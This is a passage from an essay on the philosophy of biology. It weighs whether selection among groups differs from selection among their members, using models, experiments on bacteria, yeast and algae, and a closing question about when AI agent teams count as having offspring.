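If every group contains between 1 and 1,000 members, the total number of members is always between one and a thousand times the number of groups. The two numbers can therefore grow at different rates only temporarily. Over 100 generations, their average growth rates per generation can differ by at most about 7%, and over 1,000 generations by less than 1%. So if one type grows faster than another in the long run, it does so whether we count members or groups.

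Long disagreements are still possible. The order of A and B stays reversed for at least the first eleven generations, and a biologist may care only about those. A real environment may also change before the long run arrives. Bourrat would say that we should then calculate fitness separately for each period of stable conditions. That is sensible, but it makes a group's fitness depend on where we divide its history.

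Bourrat accepts that species may be a real exception. A small species is as much a species as a large one, so one lineage could keep splitting while another built up more individuals. But small species probably go extinct more easily, and having few members might make them less likely to split. If so, counting species and counting individuals would again give matching results. Bourrat leaves this as an empirical question.

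### What remains of the factual view

Okasha's claim that the two fitnesses can vary independently is hard to defend for groups of limited size, at least in the long run. But part of his view doesn't depend on that claim. Whether groups have parents is a matter of fact, and groups that formed from a random mix have no line of descent, however we choose to describe them. Bourrat himself thinks the distinction between the two kinds of selection is closely tied to whether collectives really reproduce or are just a by-product of their members' reproduction. An advocate of the factual view could reasonably say this is most of what they wanted to defend.

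The traits under selection also matter. Bourrat notes that in Damuth and Heisler's original scheme, the two kinds differed in whether the trait belonged to members or to collectives, as well as in how biologists measured fitness. He allows that calling them different processes might be justified on this older definition, and directs his criticism at later versions. A mollusc species' geographic range, for example, is a trait of the collective. The range still depends on where the individual molluscs live, so it doesn't support the idea that selection can be independent of the members. But it may explain the species' survival better than any list of their locations.

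Translating one equation into another does not settle such questions about causes. Martins and Nomura make this point about mathematically equivalent models in general, but still find the distinction between the two kinds of selection useful for saying what is changing and how a study assigns fitness. Okasha may since have moved closer to this position. Bourrat suggests that Autzen and Okasha's 2022 paper *On geometric mean fitness* points towards using whichever measure of fitness suits the setting, without drawing conclusions about what exists. He objects that this would make changes involving several levels hopelessly difficult to explain, because the models for the different levels would no longer connect. This would presumably trouble Waters less, since his toolbox view does not require the models to fit together.

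### Counting groups when nobody knows the map

In practice, we often don't know how the properties of members determine the number of offspring groups. Even if there is a rule relating the two, finding it may take too much work. Bourrat calls describing a population in terms of groups "coarse-graining", and compares it to compressing a photograph by replacing each square of four pixels with one. The compressed version contains less information, but it is easier to handle and may still show what we want to see. In his account, whether we should regard a collective as an individual depends on whether doing so makes predictions easier and allows some that we couldn't otherwise make.

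One of his examples is a model by Libby and colleagues in which two species of fungi and two species of algae can join to form lichens. Tracking every fungus and alga would be best with unlimited computing power, but when power is limited, tracking lichens can be an effective, though less accurate, way to predict the population's future.

The slime mould *Dictyostelium* shows how a count of members can go wrong when we do not know what each member will become. Its cells live separately until they gather to reproduce. Some then become spores, and others form a stalk that holds the spores up. Two cells may have divided at the same rate until then, but a spore can have descendants and a stalk cell will have none, leaving aside any help it gives to relatives. Projecting each cell's earlier growth into the future would give the wrong answer for both. We could correct the projection if we knew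 which cells would become spores, but counting the new slime moulds is much easier.

For cases like this, Bourrat grants groups a "quasi-ontological" status, meaning that biologists can treat them as if they were independent of their members. A biologist studying established slime moulds loses little by speaking of two processes. But someone studying how single cells first came to form reproducing groups can't take the groups for granted, and has to explain how group fitness arose from cell fitness.

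## Do groups pass from the first kind of selection to the second as they become individuals?

Okasha's 2006 book contains an influential account of how group fitness could arise from cell fitness. Drawing on work by the biologist Richard Michod, Okasha divides an evolutionary transition in individuality into three stages:

1. Members start to cooperate in groups. Collective fitness 1 and collective fitness 2 are equal, so it doesn't matter which we count.
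2. Members interact in more complex ways, and groups acquire a life cycle of their own. The two fitnesses now differ but stay proportional. If one group's members leave twice as many offspring each as another's, the first group also founds twice as many groups.
3. Members specialise so far that groups reproduce as wholes. The two fitnesses become independent, or "decoupled", and second-kind selection has taken over.

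For Okasha these are changes in the process of selection itself, although he allows a grey area in the middle where either description fits.

### From four cells to thousands

Biologists usually illustrate the stages with the volvocine algae, a family of freshwater green algae. *Chlamydomonas* is a single cell that swims with two whip-like flagella. *The Genetics of Fitness Reorganization during the Transition to Multicellularity* describes the simplest colonies as a few cells much like *Chlamydomonas*, four in *Tetrabaena* and 8 to 16 in *Gonium*. In the larger *Eudorina*, every cell grows and then divides several times to form a daughter colony, which hatches from the parent. *Pleodorina* and *Volvox* also have body cells, which *Plasticity and the evolution of group-level regulation of cellular differentiation* describes as small swimming cells that help the colony survive but never reproduce.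 The table's numbers for the larger colonies come from *Fossil-calibrated molecular clock data enable reconstruction of steps leading to differentiated multicellularity*.

| Alga | Cells | Reproductive cells | Share that reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chlamydomonas* | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| *Tetrabaena* | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| *Gonium* | 8–16 | all | 100% |
| *Astrephomene gubernaculifera* | 32 or 64 | 30 or 60 | 94% |
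| *Pleodorina californica* | 128 | more than 70 | over half |
| *Volvox carteri* | about 2,000–6,000 | about 8 | under 0.5% |

*Gonium* gives an idea of the first stage, *Pleodorina* of the second and *Volvox carteri* of the third. *Multi-level selection of the individual organism* (Michod, 2022) traces the division of labour to a conflict between swimming and dividing. A cell's flagella interfere with its reproduction, so a cell that keeps them longer helps move the colony but reproduces later. A colony can avoid the conflict if some cells swim while others divide.

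Biologists use the simpler living species, such as *Gonium*, as a guide to what the extinct ancestors of *Volvox* may have been like, but the species in the series are not successive stages of one lineage. *Genome sequencing of the multicellular alga Astrephomene provides insights into convergent evolution* reports that *Astrephomene*, for example, evolved its division of labour independently.

### What changes in the third stage

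If we count offspring along the series, we don't necessarily find the pattern Okasha's stages predict. Suppose a *Eudorina* colony has 32 cells and each founds a daughter colony of 32. The parent leaves 32 colonies and 1,024 cells, or 32 for each of its own cells, so the colony's fitness and its cells' average fitness are both 32. Now suppose a *Volvox carteri* colony has 4,000 cells, of which eight reproduce, each founding a daughter colony of 4,000. The parent leaves eight colonies and 32,000 cells, so both fitnesses are 8. Even with body cells, the two fitnesses are equal in the third stage, as they were in the first, because the daughters are as large as their parents.

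But the offspring are distributed very differently. Each *Eudorina* cell leaves 32 descendants, while eight of the *Volvox* cells leave 4,000 each and the other 3,992 leave none. A biologist could predict a *Eudorina* colony's success from how fast its cells grow and divide on their own, but this method fails completely for *Volvox*.

Michod measures this change with "counterfactual fitness", the fitness a cell would have if it left its group. A *Volvox* body cell could not reproduce alone and a reproductive cell could not survive well alone, so counterfactual fitness can be close to zero while the colony thrives. He identifies the passage from first-kind to second-kind selection with the appearance of this gap between colony fitness and counterfactual fitness. The gap is real, but it compares a colony's success with the success a cell would have outside it, so it does not show that collective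 fitness 1 and collective fitness 2 have become independent.

Bourrat applies this to the three stages. Early in a transition, cells in groups live much as they did alone, so the old measurements of their fitness still predict what will happen. Later, the group becomes the cells' main environment, and those measurements no longer predict well. Biologists can't easily remeasure every cell, so they count colonies instead. On this reading, the stages mark changes in where we measure fitness and what we can track. This explanation fits the algae better than the one based on independent fitnesses. It still gives Okasha part of what he wanted, because the cells' environment would change whether or not anyone measured it.

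In 2013, Godfrey-Smith and the biologist Benjamin Kerr treated the two kinds of selection as two ways of building a model, without committing to whether they are separate processes. In an early model, each cell might have a fitness that depends on its own type and on its companions. In the last model, each colony has its own fitness and the cells' fitnesses are no longer included. The modeller switches when the second description becomes more informative. Bourrat objects that this doesn't explain where the colony's fitness came from or why the model no longer needs to include cells. The switch also doesn't explain how colonies came to have offspring.

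### A gene that makes groups breed true

A model by Michod is meant to explain this. Each group grows from a single cell. Cooperating cells help the group produce more founders for the next generation, but defecting cells divide 10% faster. At each division a cooperator has a 0.3% chance of mutating into a defector, and defectors never mutate back. Groups therefore become less cooperative as they grow, and cooperation survives only at a low level.

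Michod then introduces a second gene, which sets some cells aside as a germ line to produce the next generation. These cells divide for 5 units of time instead of 40. If cells divide about once per unit, the chance that a line of cooperators picks up a defecting mutation falls from about 11% to 1.5%. The new gene spreads because it tends to be inherited along with cooperation, the fitter type overall. Within sixty generations, cooperation rises from almost nothing to more than 90%. The heritability of group fitness, the degree to which differences in fitness between parent groups reappear among their offspring groups, rises from about 0.6 to nearly 1.

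Rainey and Kerr objected in 2010 that the model assumes that groups can leave offspring groups. Michod replies that at first some groups are more productive because they contain more cooperators, and that the second gene creates reproduction at a new level. He is right that the increase in heritability is a result of the model and not an assumption. But every generation starts with cells drawn from the previous generation's groups, so the cycle from founder to group to founder is in place before the second gene appears and needs another explanation.

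### A life cycle from outside

*Ecological scaffolding and the evolution of individuality* (Black, Bourrat and Rainey, 2019) proposes that the environment could first give groups the ability to reproduce. The paper starts from a risk of circularity. Selection among groups can't explain why groups first became able to reproduce, because groups that can't reproduce are not yet under that kind of selection. In one of the paper's examples, bacteria in a pond form a mat around each reed. Mats sometimes collapse, and cells from the surviving mats can settle on the empty reeds. The mats therefore reproduce and die, although the bacteria have evolved no trait for producing new mats. An arrangement of this type is called an ecological scaffold.

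Their model works as follows:

1. The environment consists of separate patches, each with a limited supply of food, and a single cell settles in each.
2. The cells multiply until food runs short, and then their numbers fall.
3. After a fixed time, wind or water disperses them. The model pools all the living cells and draws one at random to found each new patch.
4. The cycle repeats. Mutations occasionally make cells grow faster or slower.

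A patch with twice as many living cells at dispersal founds, on average, twice as many new patches. Because each new patch starts from one cell, it closely resembles the patch that the cell came from. Patches therefore vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, even though their cells neither cooperate nor stick together.

In the model by Black and colleagues, the timing of dispersal determined whether faster or slower growth evolved. They ran the model 50 times, each for 200 generations of patches. At the starting growth rate, a patch's population peaked at time 16.5. When dispersal came at time 10, while cells were still multiplying, growth rates rose to the maximum the model allowed. When it came at time 30, after the food had gone, patches of fast-growing cells had few survivors to send out, and slower growth evolved. Fast-growing mutants still outcompeted slower cells inside every patch,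 just as a deadly strain of myxoma virus could outgrow a mild one inside a rabbit before killing it.

Black and colleagues then let the cells produce a second type, which eats but can neither divide nor disperse. If these sterile cells did nothing useful, selection eliminated them. If they helped the other cells to disperse, and dispersal came late, the chance of producing one at each division evolved to about 8%. With early dispersal and the same limit on growth, they never spread, because any loss of speed was too great a disadvantage. Something like the body cells of *Volvox* can therefore evolve among cells that began with no group traits.

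This doesn't fit the three-stage order well. From the first generation onward, every patch has one identifiable parent, which second-kind selection requires and Wilson's dissolving groups lack. But both kinds of selection can describe the model from the start, so it doesn't show the second kind coming before the first. Black and colleagues call the patches' properties only "Darwinian-like", and say that changes in cells' growth rates fully explain how patches evolve in the simpler version of the model.

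Michod disputes the claim that Darwinian properties have emerged here from things that lacked them. The cells already vary, reproduce and inherit, and sorting such cells into groups gives the groups those properties too, as it does in every model of multilevel selection. This is correct, but the scaffold still accounts for the cycle that Michod's model starts with, and genes like those in his model could then make the cycle more reliable. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) describes another possibility, proposed by Watson and colleagues. They think selection on individual cells can build the group structure: cells first evolve traits that let them benefit from one another's company, and then benefit from evolving traits that hold the group together. So far these are mostly arguments about what could happen, and different lineages may have taken different routes.

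### Groups that came before their members

Life may have begun with a transition that reversed the usual order. *The first major transition* (Koonin, 2026) treats the first cells as a union of protocells, compartments whose chemistry supplied energy and building materials, and replicators, probably short RNA molecules that could be copied. Koonin argues that protocells must have come first, because copying needs a steady supply of materials. They could have grown and split by simple physics, as fatty bubbles do, without genes. In that case the collectives were already reproducing, though crudely, before they contained any of the members whose cooperation biologists want to explain.

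In Koonin's simulation, protocells with replicators compete against empty ones. Some replicators are mutualists, which make their protocell more likely to reproduce successfully. Others are parasites, which use up its resources and contribute nothing. When replicators copied themselves many times per protocell division, they exhausted the protocell's resources and died out with it, and the empty protocells won. When replicators copied themselves once per division, the protocells containing them won and eventually held only mutualists.

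The result also required protocells to divide imprecisely. Suppose one contains four mutualists and four parasites before dividing. If it splits each kind evenly, both daughters get two of each, and no descendant is ever free of parasites. If each replicator instead goes to a random daughter, one division in eight produces a daughter with no parasites, whose line can outcompete the rest. In Koonin's account, precise division became an advantage only later, after replicators had merged into large genomes that a cell could not survive without.

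In Okasha's model the two counts of fitness start out equal and then diverge. In Koonin's scenario they conflict at first, at least over the short run, because the replicators that multiply fastest ruin their protocells. Copying once per division keeps the average number of replicators in a protocell steady, so success in one count becomes success in the other. The formation of a new individual therefore brings the counts together. Koonin's order of events is a hypothesis, and the simulation does not model the chemistry but assumes that mutualists help their protocell. Still, the scenario is coherent, and the three stages would describe it wrongly.

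### Telling a change in the population from a change in the records

To show that a population has moved from one stage to the next, we need a measurement that we can make the same way before and after, and that would change only if the organisms had changed. Suppose a biologist counts the cells in a pond for ten years and then counts colonies for another ten. The records pass from the first kind of selection to the second because the biologist changed what was counted, and the algae may not have changed. The algae might also have evolved body cells during the first ten years, while the biologist was still counting cells.

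A trait that helps the group can spread by chance, so its spread is weaker evidence of selection among groups than it may look. Jones and colleagues simulated microbes in which an altruist takes up food 2% more slowly but makes something that lowers everyone's death rate. With plenty of food, a single altruistic mutant had a 0.004% chance of taking over its group, about 150 times lower than if its uptake had not been slower. With a tenth of the food, the chance was 4.4%, compared with 5.8% for a mutant without the slower uptake. Groups were then so small that drift, meaning chance differences in survival or copying, nearly cancelled the disadvantage. With patchy food and occasional mixing, drift alone could then spread altruism through the whole population.

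To detect the move from loose groups to groups with a life cycle, we could mark cells and check whether the founders of each new group all come from one old group. We could also test whether the offspring of productive groups are productive themselves. Both results would show that selection among groups has something to act on. However, the patches in the scaffolding model would pass both tests in their first generation, because each patch has a single founder, which guarantees that it has one parent patch and strongly resembles it. The rise in heritability that Michod describes is better evidence than one high value, provided that the environment stayed the same during the rise.

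A stricter test is to remove the scaffold. In the simple model, the patches would immediately lose their Darwinian properties. In *Individuality Through Ecology*, Bourrat, Takacs and colleagues (2024) use "endogenization" for the process by which groups become able to persist without their scaffold, for example by evolving a sticky material that holds the cells together. If groups kept forming, reproducing and passing on their traits in water with no patches, the organisms themselves would be doing what the environment used to do.

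The best evidence for the final stage would be that members can no longer easily return to living alone. In *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting*, Libby, Conlin and colleagues (2016) describe two ways this can happen. Mutations that help a cell inside a group may harm it outside, or the mutations that would return it to single life may become rarer. They simulated populations under conditions that favoured groups, switched to conditions that favoured single cells, and timed how long single cells took to make up 99% of the population. When mutations that helped cells in groups harmed single cells, populations that had spent longer in groups took longer to revert. After enough of these mutations, single cells did worse even in the conditions that had once suited them, and some populations had still not reverted when the simulation ended. An experimenter could run the same test on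 living colonies without deciding in advance whether to count fitness in cells or in groups. The earlier tests would still be needed, because a tapeworm can't return to life outside its host either, yet the two don't reproduce as one individual.

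## What have experiments shown about how groups begin to reproduce?

Biologists have put single-celled bacteria, yeast and algae in conditions that reward living in groups to see what evolves, since nobody can watch the ancestors of *Volvox* form their first colonies. In some experiments, researchers supplied the whole cycle of group birth and death, much as the patches do in the scaffolding model. In others, they only favored larger groups, which had to reproduce on their own. So for each result we need to know how much of the reproduction the organisms did themselves.

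### Giving bacterial mats offspring

In *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity* (2014), Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues worked with *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that needs oxygen. In a vial of still broth, the cells soon use up the oxygen below the surface. Some mutants overproduce a glue, so their daughter cells stay attached after division and form a mat at the surface, where there is air. Making glue slows a cell's growth, so when a further mutation produces cells that make none, these "cheats" outgrow the sticky cells in the mat until the mat weakens and collapses.

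Cheats look like a disease of the mat, and most theories of early multicellular life look for ways to suppress them. Hammerschmidt and colleagues tested a different idea. A mat of sticky cells can't spread to new places, whereas the cheats can swim, and some of their descendants may mutate back to the sticky type and start another mat. The cheats could then serve as the mat's germ line. The researchers put the bacteria through this cycle:

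1. A single sticky type founds a mat, which grows for six days.
2. The researchers check that the mat is intact, shake the vial to break it up and spread a sample on a plate, where the two types form different-looking colonies. They collect all the colonies of swimming cells.
3. The swimming cells grow for three days in a fresh vial, where sticky mutants appear.
4. The researchers pick one colony of the most common sticky type and use it to found the next mat.

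A line of mats died out if a mat collapsed early or if either phase failed to produce the cells needed for the next phase. In a first trial, the researchers started 120 lines and did not replace those that died out. All 120 were extinct by the sixth generation, mostly because mats had not produced enough swimming cells by day six.

For the main experiment, the researchers divided 120 lines into 15 populations of eight. About five of the eight lines died in each generation, and the researchers replaced each one with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor from the same population. In the rare cases when all eight died, they restarted the population from a line elsewhere in the experiment. After ten generations, every population still contained living lines.

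People did most of the reproducing in this experiment. They broke up the mats, separated the cell types, chose the founders and decided how many copies each line received. Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues (2025), who continued the experiment, point out in *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* that every surviving line had the same chance of being copied, and that the number of copies depended on how many rivals had died. A mat's genes could affect whether its line survived, but otherwise its collective fitness 2 depended on chance. In one of Doulcier and colleagues' populations, a single line survived a generation in which its seven rivals all died. It had eleven living descendants at the end, yet several of the surviving lines tested no better than their ancestor, or worse.

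Even so, each mat had one parent, differed from its rivals and could pass on its traits, as second-kind selection requires.

### A switch between two kinds of cell

At the start, the cycle depended on the right mutation happening by chance in each phase. After ten generations, the evolved lines produced the next type of cell earlier and more reliably. The mats were most likely to contain swimming cells on day six, when the researchers collected them. The evolved swimming cells grew no faster than the ancestral ones, so faster growth did not explain the change.

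In the most successful line, the researchers found how cells switched between producing glue and swimming. A gene that controls glue production contains a run of seven copies of the DNA letter G. Copying slips are common in runs like this, and a mutation elsewhere had disabled the repair system that normally corrects them. As a result, cells often gained an eighth G, which turned the gene off and produced a swimming cell, or lost it again, which restored the glue. When the researchers reversed the repair mutation, switching became slower and less reliable. The switch arose in only one of the fifteen populations, but it spread to all eight lines in that population.

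A second repair mutation soon evolved when Doulcier and colleagues reversed the first one in this line and put the line through ten more generations in wider vials, where mats collapsed more easily. The new mutation was in another repair gene, and by the end every surviving line descended from the vial in which it arose. When the researchers reversed this mutation too, the lines completed the cycle less often. If dead lines had not been replaced, all the lines would have died out by the third generation.

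Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, ran a similar regime for much longer. They set up four populations of eight lines each, and every line had to switch back and forth between glue-making and glueless cells by mutation. Again they founded every new vial themselves and replaced dead lines with random survivors. One population died out after 48 switches. Two evolved mutation rates 300 and 350 times higher across the whole genome. The fourth went through 80 switches over 720 days of growth, and its mutation rate rose at only one place in the genome.

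That place was a sequence of seven DNA letters in a gene that affects glue production. Cells read the letters of a gene in threes, so an extra copy of the sequence garbles everything after it and disables the gene. Losing the extra copy repairs the gene. Repeated sequences are prone to copying errors, so each added copy makes the next change more likely. With five extra copies, the gene mutated in this way more than 10,000 times as often as in the ancestor. In this population, lines that used the repeat died at 10% of changes, compared with 26% of changes without it.

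Barnett and colleagues then made conditions harsher. They founded 32 lines from a cell with one extra copy, reduced the population in each vial thirtyfold, and allowed only 24 hours for each change. Most lines made the first change by losing the extra copy, and all of these died at the next step because they couldn't change back in time. Lines that lengthened the repeat survived, and after ten changes the surviving lines had eight extra copies on average. Shortening and lengthening the repeat had both produced the required cell on the first day, and they affected survival only later.

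Group success, measured here by the survival and spread of lines, rose without obvious harm to the cells. Each change had spread inside its vial because it produced a type of cell that did well there. Lines that switched early also had more time to acquire other useful mutations. Of the switches from glue-making to glueless cells, 21% of those that involved the repeat came with an additional mutation, compared with 6% of those that did not. Two such mutations together raised the fitness of glue-making cells by about 40%. Barnett and colleagues call their regime contrived, but they expect bacteria that repeatedly face an immune system to experience something like it.

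### Better mats with fewer cells

Hammerschmidt and colleagues measured success at both levels after ten generations. For the mats, they had a representative of each population compete against a marked reference strain through one full cycle in eight vials, and counted how many of the eight new mats came from the evolved strain. For the cells, they counted the number in a mat after six days. The evolved lines left more mats than their ancestors did, but their mats contained fewer cells.

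To test whether the cheats were responsible, the researchers ran a second treatment in parallel, with the same number of lines, the same timing and the same replacement of dead lines. In this treatment, they discarded the cheats and carried only sticky cells forward. These mats also became more successful. Their cells became more numerous, and the mats became less likely to produce cheats. Better cell growth was enough to explain the mats' improvement.

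In *Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity*, Rose, Hammerschmidt and colleagues (2020) reported a third treatment from the same period. Swimming cells again founded the new mats, but the researchers first pooled the swimming cells from all the surviving mats in a population, so cells from different mats competed in the same vials.

| Cells carried forward | Success of mats | Cells per mat | Switching between types |
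|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming cells from one mat | rose | fell | rose sharply |
| Swimming cells pooled from several mats | no clear change | rose | rose slightly |
| Sticky cells only | rose | rose | fell |

The first two rows differ because of a trade-off already present in the ancestors, in which strains that switched readily tended to have fewer sticky cells. When lines stayed separate, the main difficulty was producing the next type at all, so selection favoured switching. In the pooled treatment, each new mat came from the most numerous sticky type in a vial full of competitors, so selection favoured having more sticky cells. Rose and colleagues simulated both treatments 600 times with the same trade-off and found the same contrast.

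Pooling probably also made the groups more alike. If one mat produced far more swimming cells than the others, its descendants could dominate all eight vials. Selection among mats would then have as few differences to act on as when groups A and B mixed. Rose and colleagues inferred this because the new mats looked identical, but they did not measure it directly.

The 2014 paper described the combination of better mats and fewer cells as "decoupling" of fitness, as Okasha's third stage would suggest. Three of its four authors later argued against that reading in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (2022), written with Bourrat and Doulcier. They note that the two measurements covered different periods. The count of mats covered a full nine-day cycle, but the count of cells covered only growth within a mat. Measuring cell fitness over the full cycle had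 been practically impossible.

They distinguish three ways to measure the fitness of cells:

- Count cells inside one group and ignore the founding of new groups. The cell counts in the mat experiment were of this kind.
- Measure how cells would do if they could not form groups. This is close to Michod's counterfactual fitness.
- Count all the descendants of a cell, in its own group and in every group that descends from it.

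The first two can fall while group fitness rises. Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues prove that the third equals long-term group fitness once the mix of group sizes is stable. As with the mild strain of myxoma, an evolved mat had fewer cells early on, but those cells were likely to have more descendants later. The experiment is good evidence that groups can improve in ways that make their cells perform worse in the short term, but it does not show that the cells' long-term fitness fell.

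They propose that a better sign of a transition is that groups escape a trade-off that limited single cells. In cyanobacteria, for example, photosynthesis produces oxygen, which damages the enzyme that captures nitrogen from the air. One cell can't photosynthesize and capture nitrogen at the same time, but a group can if different cells do each job.

### Yeast clusters that break by themselves

In *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012) left much more of the reproduction to the organisms. They grew baker's yeast in liquid, let it settle, and moved only the yeast near the bottom to fresh food. This favored clusters, which sink faster than single cells. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* describes the same procedure with a different yeast. Each day for 60 days (about 400 generations),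 the researchers let the tubes stand for seven minutes and transferred the lowest 6.7% of the liquid. Clusters had evolved in all ten populations by the tenth round. In Kalambokidis and Travisano's *Multispecies interactions shape the transition to multicellularity* (2023), baker's yeast stayed single-celled without selection for settling.

The baker's yeast clusters look like snowflakes under a microscope, and they can appear within a week. According to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* (2015), they need only one mutation, which disables the gene *ACE2*. Without this gene, a new cell stays attached to its mother and produces daughters of its own, so the cluster grows in branches.

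Its reproduction follows from this shape. As the cells divide, they become crowded and push against one another. When the tension at a joint exceeds the strength of the bond, the joint breaks and the branch beyond it floats away as a new cluster. The yeast has no evolved programme that controls when it reproduces, and the first clusters could reproduce as soon as they existed.

Breaking also gives clusters a simple form of inheritance. All the cells on a branch descend from the cell at its base, so a detached branch has, in effect, passed through a single-celled stage. Suppose one cell in a cluster of 100 mutates and grows into a branch of 20 mutant cells. If the branch breaks off at its base, the 20 mutants form their own cluster and the 80 unmutated cells stay behind. Selection can then favour one cluster over the other. The yeast needed no special defence against cheats for this separation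 to happen.

Selection then changed the clusters. Ratcliff and colleagues found that daughter clusters had to grow before they could reproduce, and that later strains had higher rates of programmed cell death, which they interpreted as an adaptation for producing more offspring clusters. This is a more direct example of a life cycle evolving than the mats, because the researchers did not choose which branch would found a new cluster or when.

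The regime selected for clusters that reached the bottom of the tube in time, and did not directly select for the number of daughter clusters. Libby and colleagues report that the clustering yeast was about 10% less fit than its ancestor without selection for settling, probably because cells inside a cluster get less food. But when the daily settling continued, cells in clusters did better than single cells, which mostly stayed near the top and were thrown away.

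Bozdag and colleagues later continued the selection for 600 daily rounds. Pentz, MacGillivray and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles*, report that the clusters became about 20,000 times larger and 10,000 times tougher. The cells first became longer, which let a cluster hold more of them before it broke. Then the branches grew around one another, so breaking a single joint no longer released a branch. Selection for size had made the clusters much harder to break, although they had originally reproduced by breaking. *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* reports that access to oxygen held back the evolution of large clusters. The researchers add that settling is a convenient way to select for size and is not meant to copy any particular natural environment.

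Pentz and colleagues also compared snowflake yeast with yeast whose separate cells stick together to form clumps. Both kinds adapted to daily growth and settling. The clumping yeast improved mainly by growing faster, while the snowflakes improved mainly by surviving the settling step better. As with the pooled and unpooled mats, selection did more to improve groups as groups when each group came from a single parent.

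### Algae that form groups under attack

Predators can select for large size without experimenters sorting the groups. In *De novo origins of multicellularity in response to predation*, Herron and colleagues (2019) grew the single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas* with *Paramecium*, a microscopic predator that filters small prey from the water, and kept control populations without predators. After 50 weekly transfers, or about 750 generations, multicellular forms had evolved in two of the five populations with predators and in none of the controls.

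Strains from one of the two populations formed irregular clusters with varying numbers of cells, while strains from the other usually formed clusters of eight and seemed to pass through stages with one and four cells. Herron and colleagues tested the algae against predators and found that the multicellular forms were better protected. They did not make whole clusters compete to leave daughter clusters, as Hammerschmidt and colleagues did with mats, so the results do not show whether group success diverged from cell success. The researchers moved the algae to fresh medium every week, but the algae formed and released their own offspring.

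Ratcliff, Herron and colleagues (2013), in *Experimental evolution of an alternating uni- and multicellular life cycle*, selected the same alga for settling and obtained clusters that reproduced by releasing single swimming cells. Many biologists explain a single-celled stage as an adaptation that limits conflict, because all the cells in the new group are then closely related. In this experiment, the stage was present from the beginning as a holdover from the alga's single-celled ancestry, and it let a cluster produce more offspring. As with the snowflakes, close relatedness within groups was a by-product of how they reproduced.

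### When the regime stops

The mat experiments do not show that mats could keep reproducing without people. Rose and colleagues expect groups to gain this ability after long enough under a scaffold, but they did not remove the scaffold to test this.

Doulcier and colleagues grew the line with the G switch for another ten generations in vials of the original size. It already completed the cycle so reliably that few lines died, so the researchers replaced few. The mats became less durable and switching became less reliable. The researchers think selection among lines had weakened because so few died, while selection among the cells inside each line continued. Group traits thus deteriorated even though people were still founding every mat. These traits would probably deteriorate faster without that help, unless mats in a less protected setting died often enough to restore selection among them.

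Some groups have kept their form after the original conditions ended. Herron and colleagues' algae stayed multicellular for four years without predators. In *Experimental snowball earth viscosity drives the evolution of motile multicellularity* (2026), researchers grew *Chlamydomonas* in thickened liquid and obtained swimming groups that still produced multicellular offspring after 70 generations back in liquid of normal thickness. Both results show that the trait is heritable and does not need the original conditions to appear. They are weaker evidence that it would survive competition, because a laboratory strain can keep a disadvantageous trait for years if it has no single-celled rivals. Libby and colleagues cite a 20% disadvantage for mat-forming *Pseudomonas* against its swimming ancestor when cells did not need to reach the surface. With a disadvantage that large, even rare mutants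 that went back to living as single cells could take over.

*Bacteria evolve macroscopic multicellularity* (2023) describes a more direct test of reproduction. During selection, the researchers had shaken bacterial clusters apart and moved the pieces to fresh food, where new clusters grew. Afterwards, they placed an evolved strain where it could reach fresh food without being moved by pipette, and the old clusters gave rise to new ones. A second strain did the same at both its usual salt level and a higher one. The clusters could therefore complete a cycle on their own, but a single cycle doesn't show whether they would keep their group traits over many generations.

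In the experiments so far, vials kept the mats apart and a person picked the founder of each mat. A fuller test would use a tank with many separate surfaces, where cells would have to move between surfaces on their own while competing with the single-celled ancestor. After dozens of generations, researchers could check how many mats remained and whether those that switched reliably still left more offspring.

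## When does an AI agent team have offspring?

In the mat experiments, a person picked the founder of every new mat, but it was always clear which mat was the parent. With AI agent teams, people and software do nearly all the copying, and the parent is often harder to identify. Suppose engineers run the three-agent repair team a thousand times, copy its configuration twice and put its reviewer into forty other teams. Its collective fitness 2 could be 1,000, 2 or 40, depending on what we count as an offspring team.

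### Two tests for reproduction

Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, starts from the everyday idea of reproduction, in which a particular individual (or pair) is mainly responsible for producing a new individual of the same kind. This distinguishes reproduction from growth, from the appearance of something with no definite parents, and from the production of waste and artefacts. In nature, none of these distinctions is sharp. Thousands of aspen trees that look separate may share one root system, and a strawberry plant sends out runners that grow into new plants, after which the runners often break.

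The philosopher James Griesemer proposed a stricter test. Offspring must consist partly of material from their parents, and they must be able to develop until they can reproduce in turn. A dividing cell passes because its own material ends up in its daughters, while a photocopy fails because its paper and ink come from somewhere else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001, revised 2022), Griesemer distinguishes copying from "progeneration", in which parts pass from parent to offspring.

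Godfrey-Smith's main counterexample is retroviruses, such as HIV. A retrovirus causes the cell it infects to copy the viral genes into the cell's own DNA, and the cell later builds new virus particles from its own materials. Barring accidental recycling, a new particle contains no material from the old one. Retroviruses still evolve, so Godfrey-Smith concludes that evolution doesn't require material overlap. He calls this kind of reproduction "formal" because the parent determines the offspring's form without supplying its matter. His own, weaker test requires us to know who came from whom and roughly where one individual ends and another begins.

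Griesemer has disputed how far apart the two views are. Bourrat reports that Griesemer accepts the contrast between formal and material reproduction but thinks that even the retrovirus passes on material when described at a different level of detail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Griesemer's chief concern is that parents cause their offspring. On that reading, the tests may rarely give different results for software, but they constantly do if parts of the parent must pass to the offspring, because copying a file from one disk to another moves no part of the first disk.

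A thought experiment by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, from a set of reviews and replies that shares the title of Godfrey-Smith's book (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues 2011), comes close to the software case. A couple have their genomes sequenced, a program shuffles the two sequences as eggs and sperm would, and a laboratory builds the resulting DNA and places it in a human egg. Godfrey-Smith accepts that the child is the couple's offspring, though he adds that the egg provider is a parent too. Dennett thinks the case shows that inheritance is basically the transmission of information, while Godfrey-Smith thinks it shows only that a computer can help recreate a structure. We don't need to settle this disagreement to count teams, because both agree that a line of descent can run through a computer file.

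### Bottlenecks, germ lines and outside machinery

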